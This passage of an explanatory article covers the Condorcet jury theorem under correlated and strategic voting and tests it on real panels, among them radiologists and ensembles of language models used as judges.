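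Still, deference can be worthwhile even when it correlates the votes. Suppose three voters with competence 0.6 each copy a leader with competence 0.9 half the time. Their majority is right with probability 0.828, compared with 0.648 if they ignored the leader. With 101 voters, the independent group does better, with probability 0.98 of being right compared with 0.90 for the deferential group. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Mulligan in which a leader's influence raises both competence and dependence, and unlimited influence is never best for the group.

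### A single hidden factor

An opinion leader is either right or wrong, but shared evidence can be helpful or misleading to any degree. The one-factor model allows for this. It gives each voter a hidden score made up of a shared part *U*, such as how clearly the evidence points to the truth, and a private part *ξᵢ*, such as the voter's own luck or attention. Both follow the standard bell curve, and voter *i* is right when

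> √*ρ* × *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ξᵢ* > −Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the bell curve's area to its left, so each voter is right with probability *p*. The correlation between two voters' hidden scores is *ρ*, which lies between 0 and 1.

In a huge group, half the voters have a private part above zero and half below. Most voters are therefore right exactly when the shared part alone is enough, which requires *U* to be greater than −Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*. It follows that

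> majority reliability → Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

| Competence | Limit at *ρ* = 0.1 | Limit at *ρ* = 0.3 | Limit at *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the corresponding lower bound on the probability of error for panels of language models. It proves the bound for the best possible way of combining the answers, so if the statistical model is right, no other way of counting the same votes would raise these limits.

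The formula's *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between the votes. The votes are less correlated because they record only whether each score passed the threshold. At *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.3, the correlation between votes is 0.18. Using 0.18 as *ρ* would give a limit of 0.89 instead of the correct 0.83. Turkmen and colleagues avoid this mistake by finding the value of *ρ* that reproduces how often each pair of models errs on the same question.

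A one-factor group has the same competence (0.70) and correlation between votes (0.286) as examples B and C when *ρ* is about 0.455. As the group grows, its majority's accuracy approaches 0.78, close to C's limit of 0.80 and far above B's 0.60.

The bell curve rules out cases like example B. When *p* is above one half, a specific competence of 0.7 is more common than one of 0.3, and the same holds for every other pair equally far above and below one half. The one-factor model therefore always satisfies Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition that competence tends to exceed one half, and its majority never becomes less reliable as voters join. A researcher who fits this model to a panel has already assumed that a large panel does better than one member.

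### What correlation guarantees

Competence and correlation don't determine majority reliability, but they do set a floor. *More, better or different?* gives a version of a theorem that the political scientist Krishna Ladha proved in 1992. For voters of equal competence above one half, and with *m* for the effective number of votes, it says that

> majority reliability ≥ (*p* − ½)² / [(*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*]

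The floor is informative when voters are good and their correlation is low. At *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, *m* approaches 10 and the floor approaches 0.95 as the group grows. For the voters in examples B and C, the floor approaches only 0.40.

Without further information we can't raise that floor. Suppose voters are certain to be right on 40% of questions and have competence 0.499 on the rest. Their average competence is 0.70, their correlation is about 0.29, and a large enough group is right only 40% of the time. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 barely affects the average and the correlation, but it raises the limit from 40% to 100%. With 1,001 voters, the two groups are right about 69% and 71% of the time, and it would take hundreds of thousands of voters to reveal the difference between their limits.

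Ladha's floor rises to 1 if the effective number grows without limit, which happens when the average correlation shrinks towards zero as voters join. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general theorem of this kind, which also covers votes among several options and averages of numerical estimates. In a yes-or-no vote, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if every voter's competence exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount and the average covariance between voters' errors, given the truth, goes to zero.

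Correlation weakens in this way when voters influence only the people around them. Suppose 1,000 voters live in 200 households of five, and the members of each household always vote alike. The effective number is 200. With a million voters in such households it would be 200,000, so the effective number is always a fifth of the actual number but can grow without limit. Pivato extends this to social networks in which each person's errors are correlated only with those of direct contacts, provided the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. Some people may have enormous numbers of contacts if such people are rare enough.

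Pivato's condition fails when a fifth of the country watches the same television channel, because the audience grows with the population and the share of pairs who have both seen the same report stays at one in 25. It fails for the same reason when every voter copies a leader with a fixed probability. The condition is enough to make the majority verdict of a large group reliable, but it isn't necessary, since a group that copies its leader less often than the threshold still approaches certainty.

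Correlation can make a small group less reliable even if it fades as the group grows. Kaniovski and Zaigraev use a model in which every pair of jurors has the same correlation and there is no further dependence among three or more. By their formula, three jurors who are each right with probability 0.6 do worse than one such juror once the correlation exceeds a third. The largest correlation the model allows shrinks to zero as the jury grows, so they recommend the model for committees but not for electorates.

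Blocs of unequal size can also make a small group's majority less reliable. Suppose nine people vote, all with competence 0.6, and five of them belong to one household that always agrees. The household decides every outcome, so the majority is right with probability 0.6. If the household had a single vote, there would be five independent votes, and the probability would rise to 0.683. This supports the old practice of counting relatives as one vote, which Condorcet discussed. Pivato mentions a 1986 argument by Owen that, for similar reasons, an indirect vote, as in an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one.

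### Negative correlation

If voters tend to be wrong on different questions, their majority can be more reliable than that of independent voters. Suppose three voters each have competence 0.6, and exactly two of them are right on 90% of questions and none on the other 10%. Their votes have a correlation of −0.25, and their majority is right 90% of the time, compared with 64.8% for independent voters. They cast no more correct votes on average than independent voters do, but they never cast a third correct vote on a question where two already make a majority.

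*More, better or different?* describes an extreme case in which a bare majority of voters is right on every question, but which voters are right varies unpredictably. The majority verdict is always right, even though each voter in a large group is barely more accurate than a coin flip. Ladha's bound equals 1 here because the number of correct votes never varies, although the paper says the bound goes to 0.

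Pivato concludes that there is no such thing as too much negative correlation. He suggests encouraging it through a diverse electorate and a free press, and points to the opposing lawyers in a trial and the rival parties in a parliament. But the lower limit on the correlation, −1/(*n* − 1), is only −0.01 for 101 voters, so in a large group diversity can realistically only bring a positive correlation closer to zero.

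Disagreement for its own sake can also lower competence. If two parties of equal size always vote against each other, one is right whenever the other is wrong. Their average correlation is as low as possible, but their average competence is exactly one half and every vote is a tie. Pivato warns that the correlation within each faction may do more harm than the opposition between factions does good.

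In small groups, pairwise correlations can reveal little about how often the majority is right. Suppose three voters each have competence 0.6 and no two of them are correlated. If all three are right on 28% of questions, exactly two on 24% and exactly one on 48%, the majority is right only 52% of the time, less often than a single voter. If instead all three are right on 12% of questions, exactly two on 72% and none on 16%, the majority is right 84% of the time. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires counting how often all three voters are right together.

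## What happens when voters think about how their vote will count?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that people vote for what they believe. But a juror who cares about the verdict has a reason to consider when her vote will affect it, and doing so can lead her to vote against her own opinion.

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) model voters who all want the correct outcome and each have some private evidence. A sincere voter chooses the alternative that looks better on that evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting by everyone is generally not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing only their own vote.

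### A split jury is evidence

Suppose three jurors decide a case by majority vote. Before the trial, they put the probability of guilt at 0.4. Each juror then forms a private impression of the testimony, which is incriminating with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent. The three impressions are independent given the truth.

Anna, one of the jurors, has an incriminating impression. It multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, raising them from 2:3 to 3:2. She now puts the probability of guilt at 0.6, so if she votes sincerely, she will vote to convict.

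Anna's vote changes the verdict only if the other two jurors disagree. If they vote sincerely, one has an incriminating impression and the other an exonerating one. The exonerating impression is stronger evidence, because it is six times as likely if the defendant is innocent as if the defendant is guilty. The split therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 2.25/6, or 0.375, which lowers Anna's estimate of those odds to 0.5625 to 1, a probability of 0.36. When her vote matters, the defendant is probably innocent, so she should vote to acquit.

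If all three jurors vote sincerely, the majority is right 77.8% of the time. This rises to 82.8% if Anna always votes to acquit and the others stay sincere, and no juror could raise it further by changing strategy alone. But if all three copied Anna, the jury would acquit everyone and be right only 60% of the time. Not every voter can reason this way, because the reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If all three jurors must follow the same policy, they do best by disregarding an incriminating impression about one time in ten, which makes the majority right 78.5% of the time.

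Majority rule suits this evidence poorly, because guilt is more likely than innocence only if all three impressions are incriminating. The best rule would therefore require three votes to convict. Under that rule everyone can safely vote sincerely, and the jury is right with probability 0.853. Austen-Smith and Banks proved more generally that, for equally competent voters, following one's private evidence is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule makes the best use of that evidence.

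In Condorcet's simplest case, a juror who assumes that her vote will decide the verdict still has reason to vote as she believes. The prior odds are even and jurors recognise guilt and innocence equally well, so the other votes cancel in an even split and leave her with only her own impression. This rules out the reasoning in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a juror on a panel of nine believes in guilt but votes to acquit because a 4–4 split would mean that four competent colleagues believe in innocence. In Condorcet's case, the four colleagues who believe in guilt cancel them exactly. Her argument needs an asymmetry like the one in Anna's jury, or a rule other than simple majority.

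A strong prior can cause a different problem by leading sincere voters to ignore their evidence. Suppose the prior favours one alternative with probability 0.7, and each voter has a clue that is right with probability 0.6. A clue against the favoured alternative is too weak to change anyone's mind, so every sincere voter votes for that alternative, and the majority is right 70% of the time at any group size. If 25 voters followed their clues instead, their majority would be right 84.6% of the time.

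### Unanimity and the innocent

Courts often require unanimity to protect innocent defendants. This works very well when jurors vote sincerely. If each of twelve jurors independently gets the right impression with probability 0.8, all twelve will be wrong about an innocent defendant roughly once in 240 million trials. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that strategic jurors undo most of this protection.

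In their model, the jury acquits unless all twelve vote to convict, so a juror's vote matters only if the other eleven have voted to convict. If those eleven voted sincerely, they all had incriminating impressions, and guilt is practically certain. A juror with an exonerating impression should then vote to convict as well. But if everyone reasoned this way, their votes would carry no information, and the juror should go back to trusting her own impression. In equilibrium, jurors with incriminating impressions always vote to convict, and those with exonerating impressions do so with a probability *s* that makes them indifferent between the two votes.

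Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example has even prior odds, twelve jurors and impressions that are right with probability 0.8. Each juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.9, which amounts to treating one wrongful conviction as being as bad as nine wrongful acquittals. A juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* and an innocent one with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*. She is indifferent when

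> [(0.8 + 0.2*s*)/(0.2 + 0.8*s*)]^11 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.9/0.1

The left side gives the odds of guilt after eleven votes to convict and one exonerating impression, and the right side gives the odds she requires. The solution is *s* ≈ 0.58. Each juror then votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.66, and all twelve do so with probability 0.66^12, or about 0.7%.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
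|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere jurors | 1 in 240 million | 93% |
| Unanimity, strategic jurors | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven votes of twelve, strategic jurors | 0.4% | 2% |

When conviction requires seven votes, strategic jurors vote sincerely. A juror's vote decides the verdict when the others split 6–5 for conviction. If her own impression is incriminating, seven impressions point to guilt and five to innocence, so the odds of guilt are 16 to 1, more than the 9 to 1 she requires. If her impression is exonerating, the count is six to six, and she votes to acquit. In this example, unanimity convicts more innocent people than a simple majority or any other supermajority.

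Enlarging the jury doesn't solve the problem, because the agreement of more colleagues makes a doubtful juror readier to give in. In a jury of 100, *s* rises to 0.94 and the jury convicts about 0.8% of innocent defendants. If jurors' impressions are right with probability *p* and they require a probability of guilt above *t*, the limit is

> P(convicting an innocent defendant) → [(1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)/(*tp*)]^(*p*/(2*p* − 1))

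This comes to 0.84% in the example, but 23% for jurors with weaker evidence and a lower standard of proof (*p* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.5). Under majority rule, or any other rule that requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that both kinds of error vanish as the jury grows.

*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the unanimity result the "Jury Paradox". In this model, raising the number of votes needed for conviction can put more innocent people in prison. Yet people would naturally want to raise it if they agreed with the jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

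### A common aim

Andrew McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, showed that strategic voting need not harm a group whose members all want the same thing. When the group uses the combination of strategies that gives it the best possible result, no member can do better by changing strategy alone, because a change that helped one member would help everyone. That combination is therefore an equilibrium. Sincere voting is one of the available combinations, so the best equilibrium is at least as good for the group as sincere voting.

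It follows that if the probability of a correct verdict approaches 1 as the number of sincere voters grows, strategic voters have an equilibrium in which it does too. By the same argument, the 25 voters with clues must have an equilibrium that is right at least 84.6% of the time, although following the clues is not an equilibrium.

Even Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do better by their own standards when they vote strategically. Suppose they try 1,000 guilty and 1,000 innocent defendants, and consider each wrongful conviction as bad as nine wrongful acquittals. Under unanimity, sincere voting leads to about 931 wrongful acquittals and no wrongful convictions. Strategic voting convicts seven innocent people but also many more of the guilty, which reduces the total harm to the equivalent of about 717 wrongful acquittals. If seven votes are enough to convict, the total is only about 55,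 so the unanimity rule causes most of the harm.

Better coordination would help only a little. The twelve could agree that nine will always vote to convict and three will vote sincerely. This lowers the cost to 560, the best they can do under unanimity without sharing their impressions, but it wastes the evidence of nine jurors.

McLennan's theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will reach it. In Anna's jury, everyone voting to acquit regardless of the evidence is also an equilibrium, because no single vote could then change the verdict. The argument also doesn't apply if voters disagree about what they want, for example about how much doubt should prevent a conviction.

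### Retrials and talking first

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model omits two features of American trials. If jurors can't agree, the usual result is a hung jury and possibly a new trial, not an acquittal. Povilonis (2026) reports that 49 states require a unanimous verdict either to convict or to acquit in serious criminal cases. Jurors also talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) adds each feature to the model and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, according to the paper's 1997 working version, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

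If a split vote leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote also matters when the other eleven have all voted to acquit, because she then decides between an acquittal and a mistrial. Suppose that, in the example above, the evidence suggests to her that the defendant is innocent. If the others vote sincerely, she is four times as likely to face eleven votes to acquit as eleven to convict. If a retrial would be about equally unwelcome in either case, she should vote to acquit, in line with her own impression.

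The result changes if jurors first take an honest straw poll, because everyone then knows how many impressions point each way. A juror learns nothing new by imagining that the others have all voted to convict, and she can vote for the verdict that the combined evidence supports. If there are twelve jurors and each one's impression is right with probability 0.8, the probability of guilt is 99.6% after an 8–4 poll for guilt and 94% after a 7–5 poll. Jurors who require a probability of 95%, 97% or 99% to convict would therefore all convict after the first poll and acquit after the second, and none of them has a reason to lie.

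A juror who requires only 90% would convict at 7–5 too. If her colleagues are stricter, she may report an incriminating impression she doesn't have, hoping to turn a 7–5 poll into 8–4. Jurors are therefore most likely to speak honestly when their standards are similar, and the voting rule can affect how openly they talk. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen's view that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Discussion also changes jurors' competence and the correlation between their votes, which Coughlan's argument doesn't account for.

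### Do people really vote this way?

Another reply is that people value voting sincerely for its own sake, since they may want to express an opinion or follow a norm of honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even a slight wish to vote sincerely can outweigh strategy in a large group, where a single vote almost never decides the outcome. For one of 1,001 voters with competence 0.6, the chance that the other 1,000 split evenly is about 3 in 100 billion. In a jury of nine with the same competence, the other eight split evenly 23% of the time, so the wish to vote sincerely would have to be much stronger to outweigh strategy.

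In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey put students in groups of three or six, which had to decide whether a hidden jar was red or blue. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the jar, and its colour matched the jar's with probability 0.7. Some groups decided by majority, and others needed a unanimous vote to choose red, which stood for conviction. Some groups took a straw poll first.

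Under unanimity without a straw poll, many students voted for red after seeing a blue ball.

| Group size | Predicted share voting red after a blue ball | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% |

If these students had voted sincerely, the observed shares would be close to zero. The share also rose with group size, but by much less than the theory predicts. Where there was a straw poll, most students reported their ball truthfully, which fits Coughlan's account of voters who share an aim.

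The group decisions fitted the theory less well. The theory predicts that, in equilibrium, the probability of the equivalent of a wrongful conviction under unanimity rises from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six. Even if everyone who saw a red ball voted red, the observed shares imply that it fell from about 17% to 7%. In groups of six, unanimity also produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, the opposite of the prediction.

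Part of the explanation may be that people make mistakes. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction. If each of 500 jurors had a 1% chance of voting to acquit by accident, the jury would convict fewer than one defendant in a hundred, guilty or innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's limit assumes jurors who never make mistakes, so it is a poor guide to very large juries of real people. The experiment better supports their claim about individuals, at least when the probabilities are known and the task is simple. In a real trial, nobody gives jurors the probabilities they would need to work out the best vote.

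### Surveys without a threshold

This reasoning depends on a threshold at which votes become a decision, which an ordinary opinion survey doesn't have. If a newspaper asks 200 economists whether a recession is coming and prints the percentage who say yes, each answer moves the result by half a percentage point, however the others reply. No single answer can be decisive, so an economist has no reason to imagine that the others are evenly split and revise her answer accordingly.

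She might still misreport her opinion for other reasons, such as to alarm the public or protect her reputation. If a government promised to cut taxes whenever more than half the economists said yes, the survey would become a vote, and an economist who wanted the right policy would again have to consider what she could infer from a 100–99 split among her colleagues.

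## What do tests on real panels show?

To test a panel, researchers need questions whose answers they can establish independently, so they can compare the pooled answer with the members' own. Francis Galton made the best-known comparison of this kind, although he tested a crowd's estimate rather than a vote.

### The weight of an ox

At a livestock fair in Plymouth in 1906, visitors paid to guess how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Galton analysed their tickets in "Vox Populi" (1907). The guesses varied widely, but their median was 1,207 pounds, within 0.8% of the dressed ox's actual weight of 1,198 pounds. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives the same percentage.

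Errors in estimates can cancel out. If the true weight is about 1,200 pounds, guesses of 1,100 and 1,300 are both about 100 pounds off, but in opposite directions. The median is accurate if people guess too high about as often as too low, even if hardly anyone is close. Wrong votes on a yes-or-no question can't cancel this way, because they all support the same wrong answer.

Still, we can use the median to work out how some votes would have gone. Suppose someone had asked the visitors whether the ox weighed more than 1,100 pounds, and they had all answered in line with their guesses. The majority would have correctly said yes, because the median was above 1,100. If the question had been whether it weighed more than 1,200 pounds, the majority would also have said yes, and would have been wrong. A larger crowd with the same slight tendency to guess high would have been more likely to make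 that mistake.

Galton tested a crowd on only one ox, so his result can't show how often crowds get close to the right answer. Measuring that requires many questions, each answered by many people.

### Doctors reading the same images

Reading medical images comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Each doctor makes a yes-or-no judgment alone, and researchers can later compare it with the patient's true condition. They can also form as many panels as they like on paper by combining existing readings.

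Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested majority verdicts on 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. For each mammogram, the radiologists had decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Wolf and colleagues drew 2,500 random groups of each size, up to 15 radiologists, and let the majority decide. Larger groups recalled more of the women with cancer and fewer of those without it. On average, the majority was also more accurate than the best radiologist in the group. The gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

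On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without, which is better than a coin toss on both kinds of case. Wolf and colleagues also tried vote thresholds other than half for recalling a woman. With one threshold, five radiologists could detect 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist, and with another they could cut the false-alarm rate to 22.6% while detecting about as many cancers.

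By the binomial formula, a simple majority of five independent radiologists with the same average rates would have done better than either, detecting 91% of cancers and recalling only 21% of healthy women. The real groups gained much less, presumably because some tumours are hard for anyone to see and some harmless shadows look suspicious to almost everyone.

Two other studies suggest that a group can beat its best member only if its members have similar accuracy. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) found this by pooling chiropractors' and radiologists' judgments of lower-spine images. Thirteen raters had judged 300 X-rays, and 14 had judged 100 magnetic resonance scans. The groups were also more accurate than their average member. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*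 (Kurvers and other colleagues, 2016) had found the same condition for beating the best member in breast and skin cancer diagnosis.

This fits the earlier comparison of odds, by which two colleagues improve on a strong judge only if they are not much weaker.

Doctors can also pool lists of possible diagnoses instead of single votes. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined physicians' lists for each online case into one weighted list. Two physicians did better than one, and accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. A combined list can put first a diagnosis that several doctors ranked second, which a vote on first choices would miss. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy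 in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) found that pooling improves accuracy among general practitioners too.

### Questions that mislead most people

A panel can do well on a set of images overall and still get some of them wrong. Researchers call a case "kind" if most experts get it right and "wicked" if most get it wrong. A wicked case is misleading in the sense used earlier, and the experts' confidence doesn't reliably show which cases are wicked.

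*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* examines experts who diagnosed the same cases twice, months apart. Some experts gave a different diagnosis the second time. Choosing the diagnosis an expert was more confident about improved accuracy on "kind" cases, where the majority was right, but reduced it on "wicked" cases, where the majority was wrong. Experts were less confident about cases on which they disagreed with one another, whether or not the majority was right.

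Most people also get some general-knowledge questions wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's largest and most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Asking more people doesn't help, because they tend to make the same mistake for the same reason.

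Prelec, Seung and McCoy propose also asking people to predict how others will answer, and then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 85% of people to say yes. The other 35% say no, but they know that Philadelphia is a tempting answer, so they expect 75% of people to say yes. The average prediction is 81.5% yes and 18.5% no. Since 35% say no, almost twice as many as predicted, the method chooses no.

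The method works here because the people who know the answer also know that others are likely to get it wrong. It needs some people like that, so it would not correct the verdict of a panel whose members all believed the same forged document. It also requires information that the votes don't contain, which fits the earlier finding that you can't tell from a vote count whether voters are more or less accurate than a coin flip.

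### Nine language models, two effective votes

Language models make panels much easier to study, because a researcher can give each model thousands of questions under the same conditions. The results are also useful to developers, who often ask several models to grade another model's answers and take a majority vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this hope with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, with 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. One hundred people had already answered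 each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, nine models with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The first five models provide 90% of the effective votes of all nine.

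To estimate what independence would have achieved, Kohli simulated nine models that made mistakes as often as the real ones but erred independently. The simulation matched each model's error rate for each correct answer and for three levels of difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. Kohli repeated the comparison on the other two datasets and on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

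| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy | Best single model | Simulated independent majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the effective number is a reasonable guide to the majority's reliability, though it doesn't determine it. The average model was right 67.5% of the time, and a majority of three independent models with that accuracy would be right at least 75% of the time. The real panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, which is between the two.

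Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a right answer than it would have been if the models had voted independently. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%), which makes the odds 10 to 1. In Kohli's simulation of independent voting, the odds were roughly 5,000 to 1.

Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth just 1.93 independent votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

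Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Other ways of counting the votes also helped little. Weighting the models by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose own accuracy was about average, helped more, raising the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

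Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one to shared difficulty. This is probably too low, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. A question that is easy for people but hard for every model would count as easy, even though its difficulty leads the models to err together. Dividing the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three roughly doubled the share explained by difficulty, but most of the gap remained unexplained.

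### Are people more independent than models?

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators is worth 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. By these figures, people look about twice as independent as the models, but the comparison favours people in two ways.

Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers of all the annotators instead of observing the same ten people answer every item. If certain annotators tend to make the same mistakes because they share a background or a way of reading, this procedure hides it.

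The human panel's second advantage is that the correct answer is defined as whatever most of the annotators chose, so a majority of them can't be wrong. If nearly everyone misreads a sentence, their reading becomes the correct one, and a model that reads it properly is marked wrong. In AlphaNLI, which has two options, a label drawn at random from the annotators is right at least half the time on every item. The human panel therefore never faces a misleading case, while the models can.

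Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On those 51 items, an average of 35% of annotators had given the panel's answer.

This doesn't explain away the correlation between the models, however. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key, they were worth even fewer. So there is good evidence that the models share errors, but much weaker evidence that people share fewer errors than the models do.

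### Running the same model again

A cheaper way to enlarge a panel is to ask one model the same question many times. Its answers can vary because the model generates its words partly at random. The answers share causes, including the model's training and the question itself, but given those causes they are independent, because no answer is used in producing another.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small and medium-sized models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, with up to 30 copies of a model answering each question. Increasing the number of copies from two to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, while at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time. Voting seldom selected those extra correct answers because they were in the minority.

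Voting among copies of one model is a clean test of the revised jury theorem, in which reliability approaches a ceiling set by the share of misleading cases. As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted the accuracy of each model's votes at each panel size from the distribution of its answers. Across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and size, their predictions were off by less than half a percentage point on average.

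Voting among copies of a model helps more when the model reasons before it answers. Two of the 13 models did this, and a vote among 30 copies raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Their copies were less correlated than those of the other models, perhaps because a random choice early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. Reasoning may have the opposite effect across different models, since Kohli found that they were more correlated when they reasoned step by step.

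For numerical estimates, copies of a model had the same bias on each question, such as always guessing ten times too high. Averaging could not remove this bias, so a larger panel reduced the error by only about 6%. Combining five different models worked better, with a typical error of a factor of 28, compared with 89 for the average member and 63 for the best one. These errors are large, but the questions were rough calculations that could go wrong by many powers of ten. Different models sometimes err in opposite directions, as Galton's visitors did, so their errors partly cancel.

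### Models that check other people's work

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that often prompt misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times.

Li and Hai used the one-factor model to measure the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes. The median correlation was 1.00 between different runs of the same model, and taking the majority of three runs hardly reduced the harm from mistakes. The median was about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families. For voters with competence 0.7, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between the votes themselves, close to what Kohli found on a different task.

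With correlations this high, a large panel gains little over a single model. If each model has competence 0.8 and their hidden scores correlate at 0.6, the one-factor model implies that even an unlimited panel would be right only about 86% of the time. Li and Hai estimate that, at the same competence, the majority of an unlimited panel would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single model, depending on the pair of models.

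Majority rule is also a poor default when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. Approving a faulty program may do much more damage than rejecting a sound one, so a panel might require six approvals out of seven. Li and Hai measured each model's errors on half of the items, used the results to choose a threshold, and tested it on the other half. Their loss score counts wrongful approvals and rejections, weighted by the harm each does. Averaged over several weightings, the score was 60.25 for majority rule and 52.50 for the best threshold chosen by treating errors as independent. Allowing for correlations between the models' errors lowered it to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from taking the relative harm of the mistakes into account, and about a fifth came from allowing for the correlations.

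### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Panels of unequal members often do much better than their average member but worse than their best. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Individual accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%. The most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time, almost ten percentage points better than the average model, but four models did better on their own.

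When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With four options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, but only if the wrong votes are spread out. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

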